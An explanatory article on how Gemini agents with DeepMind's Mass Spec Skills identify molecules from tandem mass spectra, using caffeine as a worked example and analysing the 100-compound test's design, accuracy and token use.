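# The Mass Spec Skills test: how well Gemini identifies molecules with and without tools

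## How a molecule is identified from its fragments

On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Mass Spec Skills, a set of tools and instructions that lets its Gemini language models identify a molecule from its mass spectrum. In the company's test on 100 known compounds, Gemini identified the right molecule in about 97% of attempts with internet access and the skills, and in under 4% with neither.

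Mass spectrometry is a way of identifying substances by weighing their molecules. Chemists use it to look for hormones, drugs, pollutants and possible new medicines in blood, soil or plant extracts. A modern instrument can pick up tens of thousands of molecular signals in a single sample, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具*, a report on the release for the Chinese news site DoNews. The signals are numbers without names, and turning them into structures is slow expert work. Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity*, present their package as a combination of Gemini's chemical reasoning with software that mass spectrometrists already use. (Antigravity is the Google platform on which it runs.)

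### What the instrument measures

A tandem mass spectrometer weighs a molecule twice, first whole and then in pieces. In the usual set-up for biological samples, a chromatography column separates the mixture so that different compounds reach the instrument at different times. A high voltage turns the liquid into a fine spray, and molecules leave the droplets carrying an electric charge. They need the charge because the instrument steers them with electric fields.

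The instrument measures m/z, an ion's mass divided by its charge. Small molecules usually carry a single charge, so their m/z is the ion's mass in daltons, a unit close to the mass of one hydrogen atom. The instrument first selects the intact charged molecule, called the precursor, by letting through only ions of one chosen m/z. Collisions with a thin gas then break the precursor apart, and a second measurement gives the m/z of the charged pieces. Each charged piece is called a fragment and appears as one peak. An uncharged piece never reaches the detector, so the chemist has to infer its mass by subtraction. The resulting list of m/z values and intensities is the tandem mass spectrum, or MS/MS.

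An adduct is the ion that forms when a molecule attaches to a charged particle, most often a proton but sometimes sodium, potassium or ammonium. PubChemLite's *Caffeine*, an entry in a public chemical database, lists caffeine's m/z as 195.0877 with a proton, 212.1142 with ammonium, 217.0696 with sodium and 233.0435 with potassium. Anyone who mistakes the sodium peak for a protonated molecule will search for a compound of mass 216.0623 and miss caffeine.

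### Caffeine as a worked example

Caffeine has the formula C8H10N4O2. The masses of its atoms, each in its most common isotope, add up to 194.0804. A proton adds 1.0073, so the precursor should appear at 195.0877. Stravs, Schymanski and Singer (2014) entered this value for their measurement in *Spectrum EA030309 for Caffeine*, a record in MassBank of North America (MoNA), which is a public collection of spectra.

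A chemist can use the decimal places of a molecule's mass to cut the possible formulas down to a short list before looking at any fragments. Ferulic acid, a common plant compound with the formula C10H10O4, also weighs 194 to the nearest whole number, but its exact mass is 194.0579. An instrument accurate to a few parts per million can easily distinguish the two compounds.

The fragments give information about how the atoms are connected. NMRFAM's *Computational Annotation of MS Peaks (CAMP)*, an online tool for assigning peaks, includes a caffeine spectrum with a peak at 138.066. The exact value for that fragment is 138.0662, which is 57.0215 below the precursor, and 57.0215 is the mass of C2H3NO. The decimals again distinguish this formula from others, since C3H5O would weigh 57.0340 and C4H9 57.0704. A peak at 110.071 is lower than the 138.066 peak by the mass of carbon monoxide, and one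 at 83.060 is lower still by the mass of hydrogen cyanide.

A chemist who knows this family of compounds will read the loss of C2H3NO as methyl isocyanate, a nitrogen with a methyl group on one side and a carbon–oxygen unit on the other. The mass alone does not prove this, because a glycine unit in a peptide has the same formula and the same mass of 57.0215. The chemist also cannot tell from these numbers where all three of caffeine's methyl groups sit. Isocaffeine has one of them on the other nitrogen of the five-membered ring, but it has the same formula and precursor mass as caffeine, and the part that breaks away as methyl isocyanate is the same in both.

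### Why the reverse step is hard

A molecule's mass can be calculated from its structure with arithmetic, but there is no comparable procedure for working out a structure from a spectrum. In *How well can off-the-shelf LLMs elucidate molecular structures from mass spectra*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to complicated fragmentation and the large number of possible molecules.

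Isomers, different molecules with the same formula, are the most obvious obstacle to identification. Theophylline (an asthma drug), theobromine (the bitter stimulant in cocoa) and paraxanthine (the main product of caffeine in the human body) are all C7H8N4O2. Each is caffeine with one methyl group missing, and weighing the intact molecule, however precisely, cannot tell them apart. Sepman, Tshepelevitsh and colleagues (2022), in *Protomer Formation Can Aid the Structural Identification of Caffeine Metabolites*, fragmented all three and compared the fragments. The table gives the main losses they observed, with m/z values calculated from the formulas.

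| Compound | Methyl groups at positions | Protonated precursor | Main loss | Fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 1, 3, 7 | 195.0877 | methyl isocyanate | 138.0662 |
| Theobromine | 3, 7 | 181.0720 | isocyanic acid, or water | 138.0662, or 163.0614 |
| Theophylline | 1, 3 | 181.0720 | methyl isocyanate | 124.0505 |
| Paraxanthine | 1, 7 | 181.0720 | methyl isocyanate | 124.0505 |

Fragments distinguish theobromine from theophylline, but they are much less useful for distinguishing theophylline from paraxanthine, which share a precursor and a main fragment. Sepman and colleagues found a difference between those two only by also measuring ion mobility, which is how fast ions drift through a gas. Paraxanthine gave two peaks and theophylline gave one. The table also shows that caffeine and theobromine produce a fragment of the same mass from different precursors, so a single peak can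 be good evidence for part of a structure but poor evidence for the whole molecule.

Some structural differences barely show in a molecule's fragments. Bittremieux, Avalon and colleagues (2023), in *Open access repository-scale propagated nearest neighbor suspect spectral library for untargeted metabolomics*, searched for relatives of hexanoylcarnitine, a molecule involved in energy metabolism, and found a compound lighter by 2.016, the mass of two hydrogen atoms. They concluded that its six-carbon tail had an extra double bond, but could not determine where in the tail the bond was or which way the chain bent around it.

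Molecules also break in less orderly ways than their drawn structures suggest. Caffeine's six-membered ring has to open in two places to lose methyl isocyanate. *Evaluating the Accuracy of the QCEIMS Approach for Computational Prediction* simulated this kind of loss in related ring compounds, under a harsher method of ionisation, and traced it to a rearrangement in which two bonds of the ring break almost at once. The caffeine list from NMRFAM also has a peak at 151.098, which is below the precursor by 43.990, the mass of carbon dioxide. Caffeine's two oxygen atoms are on different carbons, so breaking bonds alone can't remove them as carbon dioxide. The atoms must have formed new bonds along the way, and a program that only breaks bonds couldn't explain the peak.

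The same compound also gives different spectra under different instrument conditions, because more energetic collisions leave less of the precursor and more of the small pieces, so libraries store several spectra per compound. Stravs, Schymanski and Singer (2014), in *Spectrum EA030314 for Caffeine*, measured caffeine again on the same model of instrument, with a different way of breaking the ions and a different energy setting. The solvent can also change a spectrum enough that a chemist could easily mistake one compound for two. When Sepman and colleagues sprayed theobromine from water, the form of the ion that tends to lose water outnumbered the other form by ten to one. When they sprayed it from acetonitrile, a common laboratory solvent, the form that loses isocyanic acid was more abundant by about three to one.

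### Three routes to an answer

The most direct way to identify a molecule is to match its spectrum to one already recorded. A spectral library holds measured spectra of known compounds, and a program scores the unknown spectrum against them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a library that has been used since 1988 on samples ranging from food and cosmetics to space rocks, according to Forensic Magazine's *NIST Expands MS Library to Identify Unknown Substances*. A close match is strong evidence because it compares one measurement with another. In their own library searches, Bittremieux and colleagues accepted a match only if the similarity was at least 0.8, where 1 means identical, and the spectra had at least six peaks in common. But libraries hold spectra for only roughly 10,000 to 100,000 structures, and they grow slowly. *MAD HATTER Correctly Annotates 98%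 of Small Molecule Tandem Mass Spectra* explains that nearly every reference spectrum comes from a pure sample, which the laboratory usually has to buy from a vendor, and that coverage depends on the number of compounds, so a second spectrum of caffeine doesn't increase it. *Evaluation of MassFrontier, MetFrag, MS-FINDER, and SIRIUS for Metabolite Annotation* reports that an earlier library search had named four of 28 signals from a study of patients with depressive disorders, and two of those were weak matches.

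PubChem, the large public structure database run by the US National Institutes of Health, lists about 100 million structures, at least a thousand times as many as any spectral library covers. Most have no measured spectrum to compare against, but each structure determines a formula and therefore a mass. The chemist works out the likely formula from the precursor and retrieves every structure that has it. A program then ranks these candidates by how well each could account for the measured fragments. For a protonated precursor at 181.0720, the candidates would include theobromine, theophylline and paraxanthine, and a strong peak at 138.0662 would move theobromine up the list. This ranking relies on predictions of how a molecule should break, which are weaker evidence than a match between two measurements, and close isomers can get nearly the same score. The correct structure also has to be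 in the database.

De novo generation builds a structure from the spectrum itself, without searching any list. It is the only one of these methods that can find a molecule nobody has catalogued. *MolDiscovery* presents it as an alternative to searching tens of thousands of reference spectra or millions of known structures. That paper is about finding known molecules, but biologists looking for new antibiotics, for example, need the unknown ones too. The space of possible answers is much larger with de novo generation, because it includes everything the formula allows, even structures no chemist has ever made. Language models can at least write the answers down, because chemists have a text notation for molecules, in which caffeine is CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C. Each capital C is a carbon atom, and moving a single one can turn the string into a different compound. When Gemini had neither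 internet access nor the skills, it had to work this way or rely on what it remembered from training.

### The spectra nobody can name

Most measured spectra are never identified. Spectral libraries can annotate about 5% of them on average and 10% for human samples, according to both DeepMind's release, as reported by 杨, and Bittremieux and colleagues. Chemists call the rest the "dark matter" of metabolomics, the study of the small molecules in living things, because instruments detect the signals but nobody can identify them.

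The figures describe library search alone, so they do not mean that 95% of the molecules are new to science. Many of the compounds behind the unexplained spectra are already in public chemical databases but have no recorded spectrum. There are also more signals than molecules. El Abiead, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) note in *A Perspective on Unintentional Fragments and Their Impact on the Dark Metabolome* that one compound can produce dozens of distinct ions, and in extreme cases more than 100, through adducts, clusters of several molecules and fragments that form by accident before the intended collision. If the library holds only the protonated form of a compound, its sodium adduct may well go unannotated. Some spectra are also poor, with few peaks or with fragments of two compounds mixed together. For these reasons El Abiead and colleagues distinguish the dark matter of an experiment,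 its unexplained signals, from the "dark metabolome", the compounds in a sample that remain undetected or unidentified.

Researchers disagree about how much of the dark matter consists of accidental fragments. El Abiead and colleagues recount an earlier analysis of about 931,000 known molecules, which attributed some 70% of the ions seen without deliberate collisions to accidental fragments and suggested that far fewer unknown metabolites exist than many had supposed. Chi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic pre-annotation explains the “dark matter” in LC-MS metabolomics*, looked at 61 public datasets and put the contribution below 10%. The first figure is a share of ions from reference compounds, while the second is a share of signals from actual samples, which is closer to what a working chemist faces. That study's results suggest that most of the signals come from real compounds,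 though there are fewer compounds than signals, and that most of those compounds are still unidentified.

A trained analyst can often make progress on a single spectrum by searching a library, working out the formula, fetching candidate molecules and checking them peak by peak. But one study can yield thousands of spectra, too many for an analyst to work through this way. DeepMind gives this routine to an agent, a language model that can run programs, read their output and choose what to do next. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent can use for a specialised task. For example, the *matchms* skill on skills.sh, which comes from outside DeepMind, covers how to use a Python package for comparing tandem mass spectra and which jobs to leave to other software.

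## What Mass Spec Skills do, step by step

Google built Mass Spec Skills with analytical chemists, using open-source tools from the mass spectrometry community, according to *准确率从 4% 暴涨至 97%！谷歌 DeepMind 给 AI 装上“化学外挂”，解锁质谱分析技能* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A scientist installs the Antigravity application, adds a Mass Spec plugin, then describes the task in ordinary language and states the instrument's tolerance, which is how far its readings may be from the true mass. The agent chooses the programs, runs them in turn and combines their output, so the scientist doesn't have to set up the software by hand. A scientist can also use one stage alone, such as removing noise from a spectrum or comparing two isomers. Google offered 10,000 researchers six months of free access at its highest usage level, subject to an eligibility check.

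The package grew out of Science Skills, a broader bundle that Kohli and Matias announced in May 2026 in *Gemini for Science*. Science Skills connects an agent to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, such as UniProt for protein sequences and the AlphaFold Database for protein shapes. Kohli and Matias report that Google researchers used it to analyze a rare genetic disease caused by mutations in the gene AK2, finishing in minutes work that normally takes hours. Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity*, added skills for drug design three weeks before the mass spectrometry release.

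PyTorchKR's *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시* (2026), an article on a Korean developers' forum, explains how the drug-design package divides the work. The language model plans the steps, searches databases and reasons about the science. Deterministic programs, which give the same answer every time for the same input, do the calculations on molecules. One of them is RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit developed over about 20 years. Mass Spec Skills divide the work in much the same way. According to IT之家, a language model cannot calculate exact masses, search millions of compounds or simulate breaking bonds on its own.

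### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is a folder of files. In Google DeepMind's *science-skills*, the public documentation for the Science Skills bundle, each folder has an instruction file named SKILL.md, with a short structured header followed by detailed directions. Each folder also has a subfolder of scripts, small programs that the agent can run. Some skills also include reference documents.

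K-Dense, a company that publishes skills for scientific software, uses the same format for its skill on matchms, the package for comparing spectra. The header gives the skill's name, the jobs it suits, the actions it allows (such as reading files and running commands) and the software versions it needs. It also directs the agent to another skill, for the pyOpenMS package, when the job is to find signals in raw instrument data. The pyOpenMS skill contains 16 scripts and six reference documents, according to K-Dense's *Can an AI Agent Run Your Mass Spec Pipeline?*

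Agents that support this format usually load a skill in stages. At the start of a session, the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time) contains only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. When a request matches a description, the agent opens that skill's full instruction file. It opens a reference document or runs a script only when the instructions call for one. The agent can run a script and read only the result, so the script's code need not enter the context. Loading in stages keeps the context short even when a scientist has installed dozens of skills.

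The agent could write similar code itself. Scripps AI Enablement's *Identify an unknown compound from an MS/MS spectrum*, a guide to using agents for this task, says an agent without a skill would rewrite the cleaning filters and similarity calculation in every session, which is slow and makes mistakes more likely. With a skill, the agent runs code that somebody has already written and can test.

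The rest of this section follows caffeine through the workflow, using three established programs, matchms, SIRIUS and MetFrag, as examples of how each stage can work. Mass Spec Skills may use other programs or settings.

### Cleaning the spectrum

A raw spectrum contains electronic noise and stray ions as well as real fragments. A cleaning program typically removes peaks shorter than a set fraction of the tallest one, and any peak heavier than the precursor, since a singly charged molecule cannot break into a piece heavier than itself. It may also remove the precursor peak, which gives little information about structure. Finally, it rescales the intensities so that spectra from different instruments are comparable.

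The order of these operations affects the result. In an invented example, caffeine's precursor has an intensity of 1,000, the fragment at 138.066 has 90 and the fragment at 110.071 has 8. A filter that removes everything below 1% of the tallest peak has a limit of 10, so it deletes the 110.071 fragment. If the program removes the precursor first, the tallest peak is 90, the limit falls to 0.9 and the filter keeps the fragment. Scripps AI Enablement singles out this ordering as easy to get wrong.

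The program does the arithmetic, but the model has to read the labels that came with the data, work out whether the instrument recorded positive or negative ions, and choose suitable filters. The model also has to judge whether enough peaks remain to be worth searching.

### Searching the spectral libraries

The next program scores the cleaned spectrum against those in a library. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which treats each spectrum as a list of intensities and compares their proportions:

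similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

aᵢ is the intensity of peak i in the unknown spectrum, and bᵢ is the intensity of the library peak at the same m/z, within the tolerance. If one spectrum has no peak there, its value is zero. The score is 1 when the two spectra have the same peaks in the same proportions, and 0 when they share none. Many programs take the square root of the intensities first so that one tall peak does not dominate the score.

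The intensities in this example are invented. Each spectrum has three peaks.

| m/z | Unknown | Library entry A | Library entry B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163.061 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 138.066 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 110.071 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 83.060 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For entry A, the products add up to 100 + 15 + 2 = 117. The square roots are √129 = 11.36 for the unknown and √110 = 10.49 for the entry, so the similarity is 117 / (11.36 × 10.49), or 0.98. Entry B shares two peaks with the unknown, but the unknown has no peak matching B's tallest one, and the similarity is only 0.55.

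A high score can mislead when there are few peaks. If two spectra each contain a single peak at 124.0505, their similarity is exactly 1, whatever the intensities. Theophylline and paraxanthine could both produce such a spectrum. This is why Bittremieux and colleagues required six shared peaks as well as a score of 0.8. Entry A scores 0.98 but would fail that rule because it has fewer than six shared peaks.

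Programs usually compare only spectra whose precursors have the same mass, which for caffeine would exclude theobromine before any scoring. A modified cosine drops this restriction to find relatives of the unknown. It also counts two peaks as a match if they differ by the same amount as the two precursors. Caffeine's precursor is heavier than theophylline's by 14.0157, the mass of one carbon and two hydrogens, and caffeine's fragment at 138.0662 is heavier than theophylline's at 124.0505 by the same amount. A modified search would pair the two fragments and suggest that the compounds share a skeleton. According to skills.sh, the matchms skill offers both versions of the cosine, along with scores based on neutral losses and on entropy.

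The choice of library also matters. According to Neumann (2025), the 2023 NIST tandem library has 2.4 million spectra of 51,000 compounds, or about 47 per compound. Having many spectra of each compound makes a search more likely to find one recorded on a similar instrument and at a similar collision energy. METLIN is far larger than most libraries, with spectra of more than 931,000 compounds.

The program returns a ranked list of matches with their scores. The model then checks the number of shared peaks, the adduct and the measurement conditions to decide whether the best match is good enough. Libraries cover caffeine so well that the search would probably end here, and the later steps would serve only as a check. If there is no usable library spectrum, the model infers a formula and narrows down the possible structures, according to EconoTimes' *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier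 Models at 97% Accuracy* (2026). The remaining steps assume that the libraries contain no caffeine spectrum.

### Determining the formula

Chemists give an instrument's tolerance in parts per million (ppm) of the measured value. A tolerance of 5 ppm at m/z 195.0877 is 195.0877 × 5 / 1,000,000, or about 0.001, so the true value should lie between 195.0867 and 195.0887. If the ion carries an extra proton, subtracting the proton's mass gives a molecular mass between 194.0794 and 194.0814.

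A program can then list every combination of atoms whose total mass falls in that range. It discards combinations that break the rules of chemical bonding, such as those with more hydrogen atoms than the other atoms can hold. If the program allows only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, and no unpaired electrons, the only formula left is C8H10N4O2, caffeine's formula.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance, so the scientist has to state it at the outset. If it is too wide, the list will include wrong formulas, and if it is too narrow for the instrument, the right one may be excluded. For example, methyl glucoside, a sugar derivative with the formula C7H14O6, has a protonated m/z of 195.0863, about 7 ppm below caffeine's. The program excludes it at 5 ppm but keeps both formulas at 10 ppm. The list also tends to grow if the search allows sulphur, phosphorus or chlorine, and it grows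 quickly for heavier molecules, because more combinations of atoms fit the measured mass.

Fragments can show which candidate formula is right. A fragment can contain only atoms that were in the precursor, unless it picked up others inside the instrument. Caffeine's fragment at 138.0662 fits C6H8N3O, but methyl glucoside has no nitrogen, and no combination of its atoms comes close to that mass. SIRIUS applies this reasoning to the whole spectrum by building a fragmentation tree, a diagram in which each fragment has a formula and each branch is a plausible loss. The formula that best accounts for all the peaks together ranks first.

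SIRIUS can also use the isotope pattern, if the instrument recorded the intact ion before selecting it. About one carbon atom in 90 is the heavier isotope carbon-13, so a small second peak appears about one mass unit above the main one. Its height should be about 10% of the main peak's for caffeine and 8% for methyl glucoside. This small difference helps only if the instrument measures intensities accurately.

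The calculations in this step are exact, but the model has to supply or confirm which elements to allow and which adduct to assume. A wrong adduct is a serious error because it can't be detected from the arithmetic. If the agent mistook caffeine's sodium peak for a protonated molecule, the program might well return several plausible formulas, all of them wrong. A careful agent would try more than one adduct and compare how well the resulting formulas explain the fragments.

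### Fetching candidates from structure databases

Once the agent has a formula, it searches a structure database for every compound with that formula. The public Science Skills repository already contained skills for querying PubChem and ChEMBL, a database of molecules with known biological effects, when PyTorchKR examined it in early November 2026.

A PubChem search for C8H10N4O2 would return caffeine and its isomers, including isocaffeine and enprofylline, an asthma drug with a three-carbon propyl chain in place of caffeine's three separate methyl groups. A program can then merge duplicates, such as versions of a compound that differ only in their isotopes, as well as mirror-image forms, which a tandem spectrum cannot distinguish.

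The model chooses where to search and how far to narrow the list, and the database retrieves the candidates. If the sample is coffee, for example, the model might search a collection of plant compounds first. Such choices save time but can remove the right answer before it is compared with the spectrum. As a milder alternative, MetFrag can raise a compound's score based on how many publications or patents mention it. This would strongly favor caffeine over a rare isomer, even if the isomer was the molecule in the sample.

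### Breaking each candidate apart in software

The agent now has a list of structures with the right mass and must work out which could have produced the observed fragments. It uses in-silico fragmentation, which simulates the break-up of a molecule in software. The simplest method treats a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. The program cuts one or more bonds, calculates the mass of each piece, adds the mass of a proton and looks for a measured peak within the tolerance. It repeats this for every permitted set of cuts and counts the measured peaks that match.

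Splitting a ring takes at least two cuts, because a ring with one broken bond is still a single piece. The table shows the method applied to four of caffeine's peaks, with cuts worked out from caffeine's structure.

| Measured peak | What leaves caffeine | Bonds cut |
|---|---|---|
| 138.066 | methyl isocyanate | two in the six-membered ring |
| 110.071 | methyl isocyanate and the carbon–oxygen unit next to it | two in the six-membered ring |
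| 83.060 | the same atoms, plus hydrogen cyanide | two in each ring |
| 151.098 | carbon dioxide | no simple set of cuts |

Simple cuts to caffeine therefore explain three of the four peaks. A program with no limit on the number of cuts could also match the fourth, by removing a carbon–oxygen unit from one place and an oxygen atom from another. That gives the right mass, but it is not a believable way for caffeine to break. Programs limit the number of cuts partly to avoid such coincidences, and partly because each additional cut steeply increases the number of possible pieces.

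A simple count also treats all explanations as equally good. MetFrag gives more credit for explaining heavy and intense peaks, and less when the explanation requires breaking strong bonds. For example, to explain the peak at 138.066 with enprofylline, the program must cut the molecule's six-membered ring twice, break the propyl chain and add a hydrogen atom. The resulting mass is correct, but caffeine needs fewer cuts and no added hydrogen, so it should rank higher.

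Isocaffeine is much harder to rule out because all three explained peaks require the same number of cuts as in caffeine. The two candidates would get nearly identical scores, and rereading the list would not help the agent choose between them.

Other methods go beyond counting. One component of SIRIUS uses machine learning to predict a molecule's structural features, such as a particular ring or chemical group, and then looks for candidates with those features. Another approach predicts each candidate's complete spectrum, including the height of each peak, and compares it with the measured one. *MassSpecGym* (2024), a public benchmark for machine learning on tandem spectra, has separate challenges for predicting spectra and for finding the right molecule in a list of candidates. Cutting bonds takes less computation than predicting a complete spectrum, but it gives only the masses of possible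 fragments, not the heights of their peaks.

The program scores the candidates, but the model has to interpret the scores. The model can check whether the proposed losses make chemical sense, have the program compare the leading isomers more closely, or try another formula if no candidate explains the main peaks. For caffeine and isocaffeine, it might favor caffeine because caffeine is far more common. That is a reasonable argument about what the sample probably contains, but it adds nothing to the evidence from the spectrum.

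### Writing a report that a chemist can check

Finally, the agent writes a report that sets out the chain of evidence for a chemist to review, according to IT之家. The proposed structure is putative, meaning it is the best explanation so far and still needs confirmation. If no database contains the molecule, the agent can supply a likely formula and a table of labelled peaks as a starting point.

For caffeine, a useful report would list each peak with its assigned formula and the error in ppm. For example, the peak at 138.066 is 0.0002 below the calculated value of 138.0662, an error of about 1.4 ppm, well within the tolerance. The report would also give the adduct, the databases searched, the scores of the leading candidates and the reason for preferring one. It should list isocaffeine as an alternative and mark the peak at 151.098 as unexplained or as the product of a rearrangement.

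Programs compute the numbers in such a report, while the model chooses which ones to include and writes the explanation. A chemist can recompute any mass or similarity score and get the same value, but the model's judgements need a different kind of check. Many environmental chemists grade identifications on a five-level scale, from an exact mass alone up to a match with a pure sample measured on the same instrument. The agent can't reach the top level because it has no access to a pure sample. To decide between caffeine and isocaffeine, a chemist would have to buy or make both compounds and measure them alongside the unknown.

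## The test on 100 compounds and its results

DeepMind tested the agent on compounds with known structures so that it could mark each answer right or wrong. Brunck and colleagues presented the test with the release. According to EconoTimes, the 100 spectra came from the Enamine REAL MS/MS collection, which MoNA hosts. Enamine sells compounds for drug discovery, and REAL, short for "readily accessible", is its catalogue of molecules it can make to order from building blocks in stock.

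### How DeepMind chose the spectra

DeepMind confirmed that every test compound's structure was in PubChem. An agent that searched PubChem by the right formula would therefore get the correct structure among its results, and the test does not cover molecules that are not in PubChem.

DeepMind also left out recordings with too few useful fragments. Analysts often filter spectra this way. The cleaning recipe from Scripps AI Enablement, for example, drops any spectrum with fewer than five peaks and reports how many it dropped. The filter is useful in a test because a spectrum with a single peak may fit several isomers equally well, so an agent's score on it would mostly be luck.

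The filter makes the score higher than a laboratory should expect across all the spectra its instrument records. For example, if a filter removed one spectrum in five, a 97% success rate on the rest would mean correct answers for just under 78% of the original set.

### The models and the three conditions

DeepMind ran three models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon and Carbon are frontier models, meaning that they are among the most capable available. Flash is a lightweight model, built to be faster and cheaper than the company's largest models. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Laurent, 2026) dates its release to 2 September 2026 and counts it as the third Flash model in about six weeks. Flash can take in about a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word) and can generate up to 64,000 in one response. A spectrum with 100 peaks takes up a few thousand tokens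 at most, well within the input limit.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the no-access condition, it had neither internet access nor the Mass Spec Skills package, so it had to answer from the spectrum and its training. In the internet-only condition, it could go online but had to work out its own method of analysis. In the skills condition, it had both internet access and the package.

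The test included three attempts at every spectrum. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pick a different filter or database on a second run and reach a different answer. Scripps AI Enablement warns that two people who process the same file by hand will also get different annotations. If DeepMind gave each model three attempts at each spectrum in each condition, there were 300 attempts for every combination of model and condition, and 2,700 in total.

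### What counted as a correct answer

DeepMind scored answers by exact match, so only the correct structure counted. An agent that answered isocaffeine for a caffeine spectrum would get no credit, even though the two molecules have the same formula, ring system and number of methyl groups. A chemist might still find that answer useful, so exact match understates how much the agent learned from the spectra it got wrong, but it leaves little room for generous marking.

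The scorer still has to recognise the same molecule in different notations. For example, caffeine can be correctly written as CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C or as Cn1cnc2c1c(=O)n(C)c(=O)n2C. Chemists usually use a program to convert each structure to a standard code such as the InChIKey, which has 27 characters. The first 14 depend on which atoms are joined to which, and the later ones depend on details such as the arrangement of the atoms in space. The codes for the two mirror-image forms of the amino acid alanine both begin with QNAYBMKLOCPYGJ but differ after that. A scorer can therefore ignore the difference between mirror images by comparing only the first 14 characters.

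Runs that lasted more than an hour counted as failures, so the failures include slow runs as well as wrong structures. The rule is fair for a tool meant for studies with thousands of spectra, where an hour per spectrum would be impractical.

DeepMind excluded temporary infrastructure errors and quota errors, which occur when a server fails or a user reaches a usage limit. These errors have little to do with chemistry, so excluding them is reasonable if they occur at random. But quota errors may be more common on difficult spectra, because an agent that struggles uses more of its allowance. Suppose 10 of 300 attempts ended in such errors and the agent succeeded in 281 of the other 290. Its score would be 96.9% with the errors excluded and 93.7% if they counted as failures. If DeepMind reran the interrupted attempts, the problem would mostly disappear.

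IT之家 describes the internet access as restricted, but neither it nor EconoTimes reports which sites were inaccessible, whether the prompt gave the formula, tolerance and adduct along with the peaks, or how the scoring treated stereochemistry (the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space).

The restriction matters because MoNA publishes each spectrum next to the name of its compound, and an agent with full access to the site might be able to look up the answer.

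The task was easier if the prompt included the formula, because the agent could go straight to the structure database without the risk of starting from the wrong adduct or formula, though it still had to choose among isomers. In that case, the scores near 97% are somewhat less impressive, and the scores below 4% reflect even poorer performance.

The results limit how much stereochemistry can have mattered. A tandem spectrum cannot distinguish mirror-image forms, so an agent that had to name the right one of two would have guessed wrong half the time. Six such compounds among the 100 would have produced three wrong answers on average, which accounts for all the errors in a 97% score. Either the scoring ignored mirror images, or very few compounds forced the agent to guess. It would not have to guess if, for example, the database listed only one of the two forms.

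### Accuracy in each condition

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. EconoTimes reports error rates for the internet-only condition, so the table's figures for that condition are 100% minus the error rate.

| Model | No access | Internet only | Internet and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | under 4% | under 25% | about 97% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 4% | about 67 to 75% | about 97% |
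| Gemini 4 Carbon | under 4% | about 67 to 75% | about 97% |

Out of 300 attempts, each model answered at most 11 correctly without tools and about 291 with the skills. With internet access alone, Flash answered fewer than 75 correctly, and the two frontier models answered roughly 200 to 225 each.

The frontier models, Argon and Carbon, were far ahead of Flash when all three had internet access and no skills. The difference disappeared when all three had the skills. Flash with the skills also beat Argon and Carbon without them by at least 22 percentage points, so on these spectra a laboratory would have done better by adding the skills than by switching to a larger model.

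Flash's failed attempts fell from more than 225 to about nine, a factor of at least 25. Failures for Argon and Carbon fell from between 75 and 100 to about nine, a factor of roughly eight to 11.

EconoTimes reports the internet-only errors as a share of attempts, while IT之家 reports them as a share of spectra missed. Because each spectrum was attempted three times, the two shares can be very different. For example, a model that gets every spectrum right twice and wrong once fails on a third of its attempts, but it misses no spectra if two correct attempts are enough, and all of them if all three must be correct. The counts of attempts above are from EconoTimes, which describes the test in more detail.

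EconoTimes says the models reached 97% at "identifying and verifying" molecules. "Verifying" here can only mean that the agent checked its proposed structure against the measured fragments. DeepMind's scorer, which had the true structures, determined whether the answer was right.

### Fewer tokens for each attempt

The models also generated less text with the skills. Generated tokens per attempt fell nearly fourfold for Flash, by half for Argon and by nearly a fifth for Carbon. The comparison is presumably with the internet-only condition, since both news accounts attribute the fall to adding the skills. A likely reason is that an agent with ready-made scripts does not have to write and correct its own.

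A laboratory cares more about how many tokens it uses per correct answer. With internet access alone, Flash succeeded in fewer than one attempt in four, so it needed more than four attempts on average for each correct answer. With the skills, it needed just over one, and each attempt was nearly four times shorter. If "nearly fourfold" means 3.8 times, multiplying the two effects gives a reduction in tokens per correct answer by a factor of at least 3.8 × 0.97 / 0.25, or about 15. The same calculation gives a factor of about 2.6 to 2.9 for Argon and 1.6 to 1.8 for Carbon.

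These factors probably understate the practical benefit for Flash, because a scientist with a real unknown can't tell which of four conflicting answers is correct.

Generated tokens are only part of the cost of running an agent. The model also has to read the skill's instructions, each program's output and its own earlier steps, and providers usually charge for that input as well. A skill with long instructions could reduce the text a model writes while increasing the text it reads. The programs need computing time too. IT之家 gives the reductions per round of interaction, whereas EconoTimes gives them per attempt, which may include many rounds. If the per-round description is accurate, the saving over a whole attempt would also depend on whether the skills changed the number of rounds.

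### How precise the 97% figure is

A test on 100 spectra gives only an estimate of how an agent would do on all the spectra that DeepMind could have chosen in the same way. Another 100 from the same collection might have included slightly more or fewer difficult isomers. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated would contain the true success rate.

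The usual textbook method works badly when a score is close to 100%. For 97 correct out of 100, it gives a range of 93.7 to 100.3%, and no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of spectra, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.97 and n = 100, the formula becomes (0.9892 ± 0.0386) / 1.0384, or 91.5% to 99.0%. The failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 1% to about 8%.

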